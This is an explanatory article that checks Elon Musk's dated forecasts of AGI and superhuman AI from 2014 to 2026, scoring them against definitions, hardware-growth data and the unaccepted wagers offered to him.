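# Elon Musk's dated predictions of AGI and superhuman AI since the founding of xAI

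## What Musk has been predicting, and what he said before xAI

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, announced xAI, a company to develop artificial intelligence, in July 2023. Since then he has repeatedly predicted when AI will match or surpass people. His dates refer to three different milestones: AI that can do the computer work a person does, AI that is smarter than any single person, and AI that is smarter than all people put together. He has also given odds that one of xAI's models would reach human-level intelligence, and in November 2026 he declared that superintelligence "has arrived".

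Before founding xAI, Musk co-founded OpenAI, the laboratory that later made ChatGPT, in 2015. He left its board in February 2018. OpenAI (2018) said that Tesla was becoming more focused on AI and that his departure would remove a possible conflict of interest. While Musk was suing the company, OpenAI (2024) published emails and messages to show that he had sought majority ownership and control of a planned for-profit company, that his co-founders had refused, and that in January 2018 he thought OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

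Musk registered a firm called X.AI in Nevada in March 2023 and announced it on 12 July, according to a Reuters report carried by TechCentral. Two days later he said the plan was "to build a good AGI" whose purpose would be to understand the universe. McBride and Metz (2023), in *Elon Musk asks why there's no 'massive evidence of aliens'*, counted twelve early staff, including Musk, most of whom had worked at Google or its AI laboratory DeepMind. The company's language models are named Grok, followed by a version number.

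xAI has changed hands since, though Musk has controlled it throughout. It bought X, the social network that used to be Twitter, with effect from 28 March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI with effect from 2 February 2026; both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for selling shares to the public. Investors in xAI were to receive 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each share they held, on terms that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026). People familiar with the deal gave the same two valuations to the reporters of Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In July 2026 the company took the name SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported. Most of the predictions are older than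 that change, so xAI remains the more useful name.

### Definitions

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI with the general ability of a human. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), two critics of Musk's forecasts, described it in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* as AI "with the power and flexibility of human intelligence". McBride and Metz described it as technology able to understand or learn the tasks that humans can. These definitions differ slightly, since a system might be able to learn any office job and still do most of them badly. Neither specifies whether the human standard is the average adult or the trained professional. Musk has used the term in several senses, so a date he gives for AGI means little unless one knows which sense he had in mind.

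News reports tend to define superintelligence loosely, as AI that is "smarter than humans". In July 2023 Musk defined it more strictly, as AI that is smarter than any human at anything. By his definition, an AI that outdid every scientist at science but cooked worse than a good chef would not be superintelligent.

Two further terms help sort his statements. The one-human threshold is the point at which an AI is smarter than the smartest individual person. In a 2024 interview reported by Cheddar, Musk used the phrase "smarter than any one human". The phrase is easy to misread, and Cheddar's headline referred instead to "some humans", a lower bar that machines already meet on tasks such as arithmetic. The all-humans threshold is the point at which AI in total exceeds the intelligence of everyone alive. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, based on an interview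 from July 2026, uses the wording "the sum of all human intelligence".

Suppose a company builds a system that can learn bookkeeping, contract law or translation about as well as a capable graduate. That is AGI by most definitions, but the best mathematician and the best lawyer still outperform it in their own fields, so it has not crossed the one-human threshold. Now suppose the company improves the system until it beats the leading person in every field, but has only enough chips to run a thousand copies. It has then crossed the one-human threshold but probably not the all-humans threshold, because eight billion people still do far more thinking in a day than a thousand copies do.

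The example also shows a problem with the all-humans threshold, which depends on how many copies are running as well as how good each one is. A company could approach it by buying chips without improving the model. Ten billion copies of the first system, the capable graduate, might exceed humanity by simple headcount even if none of them could outthink an expert. Intelligence probably does not add up this way, since a large group of average chess players does not play as well as a grandmaster. The phrase "all humans combined" also does not specify how to combine their intelligence.

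Most of Musk's dated predictions are about AI from any company, including xAI's rivals, but some are about Grok, and only xAI can fulfil those. The predictions about Grok are harder to fulfil by the same date, because xAI itself must have succeeded by then. They are also closer to claims about a product. By June 2026 Musk was preparing to sell the public shares in the company that makes Grok, and he expected to keep about 82% of the votes, according to SpaceX's figures.

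### What makes a prediction checkable

Musk considers himself a good forecaster whom others wrongly doubt. "People don't realise that what I'm saying will come to pass," he told The Economist. One can test that claim if his predictions are specific enough to be right or wrong.

A testable prediction needs four things. The first is an event, described well enough that a stranger would recognise it. The second is a date. Musk once told an interviewer that digital intelligence "will exceed biological intelligence by a substantial margin" (Axios, *Elon Musk*), but he gave no date, so the prediction can never be shown to be wrong. The third is a probability, because "likely" covers anything from slightly better than even to nearly certain. The fourth is a set of resolution criteria, meaning tests that both sides accept in advance as deciding the matter.

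Probabilities matter more than they may seem to. If someone gives an event a 30% chance and it does not happen, the forecast was not wrong, and only a long run of such forecasts can show whether the numbers are any good. The usual method is to write 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, subtract that from the probability, and square the difference:

(probability − outcome)²

The average over many forecasts is the Brier score, and lower is better. A person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time.

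Musk's best-known prediction from before xAI lacks a clearly defined event and a probability, as forecasts often do. At the end of May 2022 he wrote on Twitter that 2029 "feels like a pivotal year" and added, "I'd be surprised if we don't have AGI by then." The Next Web's *Why is Elon Musk too chicken to take a measly $500K bet* (2022) quotes the tweet. He gave a date, though "by then" could mean the start or the end of 2029. He didn't define AGI, which people define differently, and he wrote "surprised" instead of giving a probability. The forecast can't be scored properly without that probability. If 2029 ends without AGI, his Brier score would be 0.81 if he meant 90%, which is very bad, but 0.36 if he meant 60%, which is a modest miss.

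Musk gives no resolution criteria, though they can be written even for something as vague as AGI. When Wadhwa and Marcus offered Musk a wager on the tweet, they listed five tests, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, and would have conceded if AI passed three.

### Predictions before July 2023

Musk's earliest dated warning is a comment he posted on Edge.org in 2014 and then removed. A forum post, *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, preserves the text. He wrote that progress in AI, excluding "narrow" AI built for single tasks, was "close to exponential", and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast it was. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most". Reese, in *Elon Musk Predicted Artificial Intelligence Would Be 'Seriously Dangerous' by 2019*, took this as a forecast for 2019,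 though Musk's outer limit was 2024.

It is hard to say what would have fulfilled this prediction. Musk predicted a risk, which can be real even if nothing goes wrong, and "seriously dangerous" could describe a machine that escapes human control or a convincing fake video. The comment does show that, almost a decade before he founded xAI, Musk was thinking in terms of five to ten years and drawing on what he had seen inside leading laboratories.

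Musk came closest to a proper forecast in a private email to three OpenAI colleagues in February 2016, which OpenAI published in 2024. He wrote that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" might not pass 50% within two or three years but would likely pass 10%. He gave a range of probabilities and a period but did not define "a deep mind". If he meant anything like human-level intelligence, DeepMind had not built it by early 2019. His Brier score would then be between 0.01 and 0.25, depending on where in the range one puts his estimate, which is no worse than guessing 50% and possibly much better.

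Musk gave this number in an email arguing that OpenAI should hire faster and work with more urgency. He added that "it is far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", so he was deliberately leaning towards the high side to motivate a team. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research chief, replied that the problem was harder than Musk made out, because several other abilities were still unsolved, including learning without labelled examples and carrying knowledge from one task to another, and the field lacked key ideas.

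Sutskever was soon giving short timelines himself. In July 2017 he wrote to Musk and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that in as little as four years OpenAI might have enough computing power for "an actual chance of waking up to AGI", given the right algorithm. He said finding the algorithm would take two to four years more, which points to a date between 2023 and 2025. In the same memo he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, which it was not. Musk's early dates were therefore similar to those he was getting from the people building the systems.

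Musk next gave odds on OpenAI itself. In December 2018, ten months after leaving its board, he put the probability of OpenAI being relevant beside DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%." He made this conditional on there being no "dramatic change in execution and resources", and said the company needed billions of dollars a year. Three months later, OpenAI set up a profit-making arm to raise capital on that scale, and Microsoft became an investor. The condition therefore did not hold, so OpenAI's later release of ChatGPT does not strictly prove the forecast wrong. The forecast also had no date. It does show how readily Musk gives extreme probabilities, which count most heavily against a forecaster when they are wrong.

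Musk made his boldest public prediction of the period in July 2020, in an interview with the *New York Times* columnist Maureen Dowd, which The Irish Times reprinted in full as *Elon Musk*. He said that we were heading for a situation in which AI is "vastly smarter than humans", and that he thought the time frame was "less than five years from now". He was confident because of his experience with AI at Tesla. He expected things to "get unstable or weird" within the five years, but not that everything would "go to hell". The Independent summarized this as AI overtaking humans by 2025, which is fair on the date but understates the prediction, because "vastly smarter" means much more than overtaking.

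The deadline was July 2025, and although the wording is loose, the prediction failed on any reasonable reading. After that date, Musk himself was still predicting that AI would become smarter than any single human, and AI cannot be vastly smarter than humans before it reaches that point. Plenty of people would say that the part about things getting weird came true, and they can't be proved wrong. July 2025 is also at the far end of the range that Sutskever had sent Musk in 2017, although nothing in the interview shows that Musk took the date from there.

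In the 2020 interview, Musk gave 2025 as the date when he thought AI would be vastly smarter than humans. In the 2022 tweet, he said he would be surprised if AI had not reached the human level by 2029. The tweet named a later date and a lesser event, but it was not necessarily a retreat, because a person can say this about 2029 while privately expecting 2025 or 2026. It is best read as a late limit on his expectations, with the middle of them somewhere earlier.

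Fortune (2024) summarised Musk's earlier position as a forecast that "full" AGI would not arrive until 2029, and presented his next prediction as a much earlier date. The tweet does not support that reading. Using 2029 as the starting point exaggerates how much Musk's timeline had shortened by 2024, and overlooks that in 2020 he had already given an earlier date for a much larger event.

Reaction to the tweet was scornful. The Next Web suggested it might be Musk's most ridiculous prediction yet and doubted that any serious person in the field, investors aside, would endorse it. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, reminded Musk that he had said in 2015 that truly self-driving cars were two years away, and had said much the same every year since. Marcus was right about Musk's record, but the scorn now looks less justified because many AI experts moved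 their own dates for AGI forward once capable chatbots appeared, as Cheddar noted in 2024. The prediction's deadline is still three years away, and it has the best chance of coming true of any AI forecast Musk made before founding xAI.

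## July 2023: superintelligence in five or six years

Musk made his first dated forecast as head of xAI on the night of 12 July 2023, within hours of announcing the company. He was speaking in an hour-long conversation on Twitter Spaces, the social network's live audio service, with US Representatives Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Ro Khanna, a Democrat. Musk said he "would be surprised if there is not digital superintelligence" in roughly five or six years, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk says ‘digital superintelligence’ could exist in 5–6 years*. Khanna said he had not realised it would happen that quickly.

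Later in the conversation, Musk explained that by digital superintelligence he meant AI "smarter than any human, at anything". He called being smarter than the sum of all humans "a higher bar" and put no date on it. NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China* quoted one of his reasons for thinking it higher, which was that people already have computers, phones and software to help them. "We already are de facto cyborgs," he said. The higher bar therefore rises as those tools improve. If they include AI, a machine has to outdo everybody on Earth while they are using machines much like it.

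### When the forecasts fall due

Five to six years from that night is July 2028 to July 2029. Musk said "I would be surprised," as he had in his 2022 tweet about AGI, and again the phrase gives a latest expected date but no probability. NBC San Diego reported the remark as a plain prediction that superintelligence would arrive within five or six years, which sounds more certain than he did.

Musk gave a second date on 14 July, when he and xAI's founding team took questions on Twitter Spaces. He said his prediction for AGI roughly matched that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had named 2029. He evidently added "give or take a year", which makes the range 2028 to 2030. That wording comes from a listener's notes, *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, because the machine-made transcript on Readwise is garbled and has "Roy Rayco" for Kurzweil and "Go take a year" for the margin. Tesla Mag's *Elon Musk Says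 xAI Aims for Safe AI* reported a prediction of full AGI "by 2029", which omits the margin and makes 2029 the latest date instead of the middle of the range.

Together the two statements cover mid-2028 to the end of 2030, although the AGI range strictly opens in January 2028 because Musk was speaking in round years. Neither forecast is due yet, and the earliest date for superintelligence is more than a year and a half away. Musk has since named earlier dates, but that doesn't cancel these forecasts. The two could also turn out differently. If AI passed both tests in 2027, the statement of 12 July would be right, because Musk had only said he would be surprised by a later arrival, but the guess of 14 July would be wrong because it was too late.

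The second statement also affects where to start measuring Musk's later changes of mind. In July 2023 he gave 2029 as his best guess, which fits quite well with Fortune's 2024 summary of his old position, that "full" AGI would not arrive until 2029. The 2022 tweet does not fit that summary.

Read literally, the two forecasts allow superintelligence to arrive before AGI, which makes no sense if AGI is the lesser achievement. Musk seems to have used the two terms to mean much the same thing. Just after making the first forecast, he joked that if this were a Netflix series, "the series finale will be AGI". Reporters covering the same event also differed on what AGI meant. Shin (2023), in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*, explained it as AI at least as smart as a human, while DailyAI's *Musk’s mission for xAI* (2023) explained it as AI that exceeds human intelligence.

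### The reasons he gave

Musk did not derive either date from anything, and some of what he told listeners on 14 July would suit a much longer forecast. He compared a data centre using 10 megawatts with the 10 watts or so that he thought a person spends on higher thought:

10,000,000 watts ÷ 10 watts = 1,000,000

That is a gap of six orders of magnitude. Musk attributed two of them to the difference in energy use between a transistor and a synapse, the junction between two nerve cells, and could not explain the other four. He said that even with a million times the power, AI could not write a better novel than a good human, and that the most advanced systems produced "nonsense" when asked how to design a better rocket engine or battery. In his view, the industry was trying to reach AGI by brute force and still failing.

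He took this inefficiency as a sign of how much room there was to improve. Tesla's engineers had found that the answer to self-driving "was much simpler than we thought", and he expected the same of AGI. The comparison is weak support for a date, given Musk's record of predictions about self-driving cars. His better argument was that AI companies would run out of human writing to train on, so their systems would have to learn from material they produced and assessed themselves. He pointed to DeepMind's work on the board game Go, where a program that learned only by playing against itself had beaten the one trained on human games by 100 games to 0. Self-play works in Go because the rules determine who won, but Musk did not explain how a system would assess whether a chapter it had written was good.

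These are reasons to expect fast progress, but they would support a forecast of 2026 or 2035 as well as one of 2029. Musk gave the date while arguing for regulation. He said it was "really not a big deal" if safety rules delayed AGI by six or twelve months. Two days earlier he had suggested that policymakers spend a few years learning about the technology before moving to oversight, which would have taken up about half the time his forecast left before superintelligence.

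### The "fundamental question" test

On 14 July Musk also set a condition for AGI. He said one could not "call anything AGI until it's solved at least one fundamental question". Humans had solved many such questions, he reasoned, so a computer that couldn't solve even one was not as good as humans. *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries* (Hawley) reported the same reasoning. Musk's example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers: "Where's that Riemann hypothesis solution? I don't see it." *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described how a mathematician and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the conjecture in November 2026.

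The word "until" makes the test a necessary condition for AGI, not a definition of it. An AI must solve a fundamental question to qualify, but it could do so and still fall short in other ways. For example, it could prove a great theorem but be unable to run a small office. Musk called the test "one key threshold", which implies that there are others.

Musk's argument for the test also has a flaw. Humans have solved many fundamental questions as a species, but almost no individual has solved one, so the same test would show that nearly everyone alive is "not as good as humans". The ability Musk described is closer to that of Newton or Einstein than to the general ability of an ordinary person, which may be why he predicted AGI and superintelligence for nearly the same date.

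Musk did not say what counts as a fundamental question, or how much human help a machine could receive and still be credited with the solution. He mentioned dark energy, the nature of gravity and the apparent absence of aliens, all questions about the physical universe, but then took his example from pure mathematics. Within a few sentences he also loosened "one fundamental question" to "one important problem".

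A member of the xAI team said that evening that the company cared especially about mathematics because a computer can automatically check that a proof is correct, and that it hoped to move from there to fuzzier subjects. Musk's next forecast was about a novel and a theory of gravity, neither of which can be checked that way.

### The DealBook forecast

On 29 November 2023, the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin interviewed Musk at the DealBook Summit, a conference run by *The New York Times*. Sorkin reminded Musk that he had admitted to overstating how quickly things happen, then asked how soon AGI would come. According to Rev's (2023) transcript, Musk asked whether AGI meant "smarter than the smartest human at anything?", and Sorkin accepted that definition. Musk said AI might not yet be smarter than all humans with their computers, but AI that could match J.K. Rowling as a novelist, make discoveries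 in physics or come up with new technology was "less than three years" away.

That forecast fell due on 29 November 2026. Its standard is almost word for word the one Musk had given the two congressmen, but its date is between 19 and 31 months earlier. Comparing a late limit with a best estimate could explain some of the difference, but not all of it, because the new date was also more than a year before the start of the range he had given on 14 July. Musk had become considerably more optimistic about speed in four and a half months.

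He did not say why. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, less than two weeks before the interview, and Musk had guessed earlier in the conversation that the company had discovered "some dangerous element of AI". That suspicion could well have shortened his estimate, though he did not connect the two.

Musk may have meant that AI would surpass the smartest human at everything, and that the novel, the physics and the technology were examples. Or he may have meant only that AI would be able to do those particular things, which is much easier.

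By the autumn of 2026 AI was doing well at short stories. Researchers at Villanova University in the United States ran an experiment with 1,682 readers and six stories. People wrote three of the stories, and an AI generated the other three from those originals, according to 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). Readers gave the AI stories the highest ratings, especially when they believed a person had written them, Губайловский reported in *Люди предпочитают рассказы, написанные ИИ*. The other main finding was that people could not tell whether the stories were generated by AI, according to dpa's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

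This is far from the gap Musk described in July 2023, but the AI worked from finished human stories and did not have to invent its own. A short story also does not test whether a writer can plant a detail in the third chapter and make it matter in the thirtieth, which is much of what Rowling's readers enjoy.

Literary prizes are harder to interpret because AI's share of the work varies so much. *Award-Winning AI Literature*, a list of such prizes, records that three of the four general-division winners of Japan's Hoshi Shinichi award in 2026 had used AI. One apparently used it only to name a fictional disease. Another, Rino Takinouchi, started with text from ChatGPT, then fixed its pronouns and faulty logic and changed the ending.

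AI-generated books are also on sale, but sales are a poor guide to their quality. The romance novelist Coral Hart told *The Guardian* that Kindle's sales algorithm favours authors who publish at least one book a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). A fair test would give readers two unfamiliar full-length novels, one by Rowling and one by an AI, with the names removed. The short-story results make it plausible that the AI's novel would do about as well, but they do not establish it, so this part of the forecast is unproven.

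**New physics.** Two pieces of work from the last weeks before the deadline could count as new physics. The more ambitious is a paper that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works for OpenAI, posted on 25 November, with four days left. Working with OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, he proposed a way to combine gravity with quantum theory in empty four-dimensional spacetime. He also claimed to recover the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Musk had named the nature of gravity among the great open questions, so a correct theory would satisfy this part of the forecast and probably his "fundamental question" test too.

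Physicists quickly objected. Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, called Chandrasekaran a serious physicist but judged that the paper "doesn’t even come close" to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. The method starts from Einstein's classical theory and converts its variables into quantum ones. Physicists can do this in several ways that lead to different theories, and none is sure to reproduce Einstein's theory at large scales. Oppenheim found that the paper sidesteps some of the problems that stalled this approach in the 1980s and assumes away or omits the rest. The physics blog post atdotde's *Quantum Gravity Solved?* (2026), whose author worked through the paper with Claude, also raises issues that need answers before anyone can say the problem is solved. For now, the theory doesn't count as having met Musk's deadline, but because his forecast was about what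 AI can do, it will still count if it survives these objections in a year or two.

The other candidate is more modest and more solid. The Standard Model, which describes the known elementary particles and every force except gravity, lacks a complete mathematical definition. Physicists usually calculate with it by treating the interactions between particles as small corrections, which fails where the interactions are strong, such as inside a proton. One remedy is to replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. But the weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, and the natural way to put a left-handed particle on a grid creates an unwanted right-handed partner. A technique for removing the partner existed, but one part of it had been unsolved for more than 25 years.

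Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, had a strategy for supplying that ingredient but could not prove that it worked in every case. Astra took the lead on the detailed proof, according to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026). Craig described the work in a guest post for OpenAI, *A step toward defining the Standard Model on a lattice*. According to VentureBeat, he calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". It remains open whether the construction behaves properly as the grid becomes infinitely fine.

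Physicists normally use "new physics" to mean particles or forces that the Standard Model leaves out. Craig and Astra found nothing of that kind; their work strengthened the basis for a theory from the 1970s. Neither paper fulfils the forecast in the usual sense. If the phrase covers any important new result in theoretical physics, there is a fair case that Craig's paper fulfils it, although a human had the idea.

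**New technology.** This part of the forecast is too vague to score without some agreement on which inventions count. AI systems write new software every day, and software is technology, so on the loosest reading Musk could hardly have been wrong. He had suggested a more useful test in July, when he complained about the advice AI gave on rocket engines and batteries. An AI-designed engine that outperformed the best work of SpaceX's engineers would presumably be the kind of invention he cared about, but he did not mention that test to Sorkin.

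If Musk's three examples only illustrated the standard Sorkin had accepted, the forecast very probably failed. Two days before the deadline, VentureBeat noted that human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies, even in the work that had caused excitement that month. Choosing a good problem and finding a way to approach it are among the hardest things a scientist does, and an AI smarter than the smartest human at anything would have to be better at those too.

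## 2024: smarter than any one human by the end of 2025

On 13 March 2024 Musk replied on X to a podcast clip in which Ray Kurzweil repeated his forecast that AI would match any person by 2029. "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year," Musk wrote. Boys Who Cried AI, an unsigned online archive of AI predictions, gives the date of the post. Inquirer Tech's *Elon Musk: AI will be smarter than humans in 2025* (2024) quotes Kurzweil saying in the clip that people now considered him conservative. In July 2023 Musk had said that his own date for AGI roughly matched Kurzweil's. Eight months later his date was about four years earlier than Kurzweil's, and he gave 2029 as the date when AI would outdo all humans combined.

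Musk repeated the forecast on 8 April in a live conversation on X with Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of Tesla's largest shareholders. He guessed that AI would be "smarter than any one human probably around the end of next year", according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk predicts AI will overtake human intelligence next year* (2024). When Tangen asked a few minutes later when AGI would arrive, Musk said that depended on the definition. If it meant smarter than the smartest human, "I think it's probably next year, within two years," according to HeraldLIVE's *AI will be smarter than smartest human next year, says Tesla’s Musk*.

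The two answers set different deadlines for the same event, 31 December 2025 for the first and 8 April 2026 for the second. Windows Central's *Elon Musk guesses AI will be brighter than people* gave the date as the end of 2026, almost nine months after the later deadline Musk gave Tangen. Musk probably meant late 2025 as his best guess and April 2026 as his outer limit.

Reporters also overstated how far Musk had moved his prediction. He had already given a date of late 2026 for the same standard in the DealBook interview, so his new date was only about eleven months earlier. The Irish Times and Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, both measured the change from 2029, which made it look like four years.

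Musk kept to this prediction for the rest of 2024. At an investment conference in October, he said AI would be able to do anything any human can do, "possibly within the next year or two", as quoted by Mind Matters. In late December he posted on X that it was increasingly likely that AI would "superset" the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. A superset contains everything in the smaller set, so the claim covers every human ability. The deadline had been more than 21 months away in March and was only a year away by this post. Musk did not push it back during 2024, whereas a forecaster who only means "soon" tends to move the date as time passes.

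### The argument from hardware

This time Musk gave an argument for his date, which Marcus quotes at length in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk said the number of computers dedicated to AI was growing "at least by a factor of 10 every year", and perhaps every six to nine months, then settled on "at least every nine months". He added that there were also "many, many software breakthroughs". He said the combined curve "looks insane", then immediately gave his guess about the end of 2025.

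When Tangen asked what the AI race was about, Musk also cited talent. He said many of the cleverest people, including some who would once have gone into physics, were moving into AI because no other field was advancing so quickly. This is a reason to expect good ideas, but he did not estimate how many or how soon.

He then described what could limit the growth. He said the constraint in 2023 had been the supply of chips, especially Nvidia's, and in 2024 was becoming the supply of voltage transformers, which step electricity down for data centres. Within a year or two, he expected it to be the supply of electricity. He joked about needing transformers to run transformers, the second kind being the design behind most language models.

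*The Irish Times*, carrying a *Financial Times* report, presented the forecast as conditional on there being enough power and hardware. Musk had given the date without that condition and listed the bottlenecks in answer to the next question. The condition makes little difference to the result, because the supply of computing power kept growing quickly through 2025, so a shortage of electricity cannot explain a miss. OpenAI's data centres, for example, grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 gigawatts a year later, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

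### How fast the hardware grew

Musk's three rates are very different from one another. Tenfold every nine months is the same as

10^(12/9) ≈ 22 times a year,

and tenfold every six months is 100 times a year. Over the 21 months or so between the interview and the end of 2025, his slowest rate would multiply the world's AI hardware by 56 and his fastest by more than 3,000.

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, has measured the growth in several ways. The closest match to "computers coming online" is the capacity added each quarter, which Epoch AI found has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI chips* credits this finding, dated October 2026, to Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You. Based on chip sales, Epoch AI found that the total stock of AI computing power, including old chips, has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. It also found that the record for the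 largest single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3 times a year. The fastest growth is in the computing power used to train the leading language models, which Epoch AI puts at roughly five times a year since 2020, with a range of four to six.

| What is growing | Times per year | Times over 21 months at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI hardware, Musk's fastest rate (tenfold every six months) | 100 | about 3,200 |
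| AI hardware, the rate Musk settled on (tenfold every nine months) | 22 | about 215 |
| AI hardware, Musk's slowest rate (tenfold every year) | 10 | 56 |
| Computing power used to train leading language models | 5 | 17 |
| World stock of AI computing power | 3.3 | 8 |
| Largest single AI data centre | 3.3 | 8 |
| New AI computing power added each quarter | 2.5 | 5 |

None of the measured trends reaches even Musk's slowest rate, and he could have foreseen this because growth had not suddenly slowed. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the largest machines had doubled every nine months since 2019. Each year, owners installed 1.6 times as many chips and each chip was 1.6 times as powerful, so performance grew about 2.5-fold. Musk may have had the right period but the wrong multiple, since he said tenfold every nine months instead of twofold.

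A kinder explanation is that Musk took the steepest year of growth on record, exaggerated it somewhat and assumed that it would continue. Across all chips, additions grew about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush to buy. Sales of Nvidia's H100 and a close variant grew faster, from an estimated 57,000 in the first quarter of 2023 to about 551,000, nearly ten times as many, in the first quarter of 2024, which ended eight days before Musk spoke. Anyone buying H100s, as xAI was, would have seen something like the growth he described. But the H100 was a new product replacing an older one, and new products often grow tenfold from a small start. By the last quarter of 2024, sales of the H100 and its variant were only about 25% higher than at the start of that year, as Nvidia began shipping their successor.

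His own company came closer to his numbers. Musk told Tangen that xAI was training Grok 2 on about 20,000 H100s and that Grok 3 would need 100,000. The company's Colossus data centre in Memphis had reached 100,000 chips by September 2024 and 200,000 by February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that xAI was probably using the equivalent of 600,000 to 700,000 H100s by the end of 2025. If the 20,000 chips were most of what xAI had in April 2024, its computing power grew 30 to 35 times in 21 months, or seven to eight times a year. A young company catching up with its rivals can grow that fast for a while, but the rest of the industry was already too large to do so.

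### From computing power to a date

Suppose Musk had been right about the hardware. He would still have needed another number to get a date out of it, namely how much computing power a machine needs to be smarter than any human. Call K the number of times more than the world had in April 2024, and g the growth per year. Then

years to the threshold = log K ÷ log g.

Musk gave a value for the growth rate g but never mentioned K, the factor by which hardware had to grow to reach the threshold. If hardware alone decided the matter, his 21-month forecast implies a value for K. At his slowest growth rate, K was 56. At tenfold every nine months it was 215, and at tenfold every six months it was about 3,200. These values put the threshold at very different distances but give the same date, which suggests that he did not get the date from this calculation.

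If the stock of computing power grows at the measured 3.3 times a year, then by the same formula AI crosses the threshold in August 2027 for a K of 56, October 2028 for a K of 215, and early 2031 for a K of 3,200. Someone who accepted the rest of Musk's argument but looked up the growth rate would therefore have named a date at least a year and a half later than his. The dates themselves are not useful forecasts, because each takes K from one of his guesses.

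K may not exist. Many AI researchers have believed the scaling hypothesis, which holds that enough computing power would by itself produce a machine better than people at everything. Nando de Freitas, then at DeepMind, declared in May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" A commentary in Fortune (2025) quoted that remark and argued that Musk's forecast seemed to follow from the same belief. If the hypothesis is true, some finite K is enough, although nobody knew its value in 2024. If some human ability, such as continuing to learn from experience, also requires a new idea, then buying more chips will never be enough by itself.

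Musk returned to one such obstacle, the shortage of human writing to train on, which he had raised in July 2023. He told Tangen that all the books ever written would fit, compressed, on a single hard drive. He now suggested real-world video as a further source, and mentioned that Tesla had a great deal of it. So in his own view, useful data had to grow as well as hardware, but he gave no growth rate for it.

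Growth in total hardware also overstates growth in the computing power developers can use to improve their models. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power together had less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was used for other tasks, such as selecting the posts and advertisements people see on social networks. The leading developers also use a large part of their chips to answer customers' questions. Their share of the world's computing power has been rising, which helps explain why training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of chips, but that share cannot exceed 100%.

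The software half of the argument holds up better. Epoch AI has found that the cost of getting a language model to reach a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level. Better chips account for part of this and better methods for much of the rest. One could reasonably argue that "tenfold a year" was too low for hardware and software together. However, Epoch's figures measure how quickly a given ability gets cheaper. That does not necessarily mean models can do harder things, and being smarter than any one human is among the hardest.

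Musk made a looser version of the argument at the October conference, where he said AI was "getting 10 times better each year" and would be 10,000 times better in four years. Mind Matters published the objection that he had not said what he was measuring. Unlike the number of chips, the quality of a mind has no agreed unit of measurement.

### The wagers

People have tried several times to get Musk to bet on his dates. The first offer answered his tweet of May 2022 about AGI by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, put up $100,000. Vivek Wadhwa, who writes about technology, matched it, and other experts brought the pool to $500,000 within days. Marcus drew up five tests with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, and an AI had to pass three of them:

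- watch a film and explain accurately who the characters are, what they want and where they are in conflict
- read a novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language, without simply joining up existing code libraries
- take arbitrary mathematical proofs from published work and turn them into a form that a computer can check

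These are good criteria for deciding whether AI has reached the human level. Some need judges, but most people could agree on whether an AI had passed. Ben Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, said the tests would represent real progress. Kevin Kelly, a writer and futurist, offered to host the bet on the Long Now Foundation's website, beside an older one between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. Musk did not reply. Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that he should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his dates were "little more than off-the-cuff hunches".

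The second offer came right after the Tangen interview, when Marcus proposed a $1 million bet that AI superior to the smartest individual humans would not arrive by the end of 2025. Moments later Damion Hankejh, an investor who runs the company Ingk, raised it to $10 million. Marcus wrote in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh* that *The Wall Street Journal* asked Musk's staff about the bet and got no answer. One of Marcus's readers set up a prediction market on whether Musk would accept, and 93% of participants, including Marcus, thought Musk would not.

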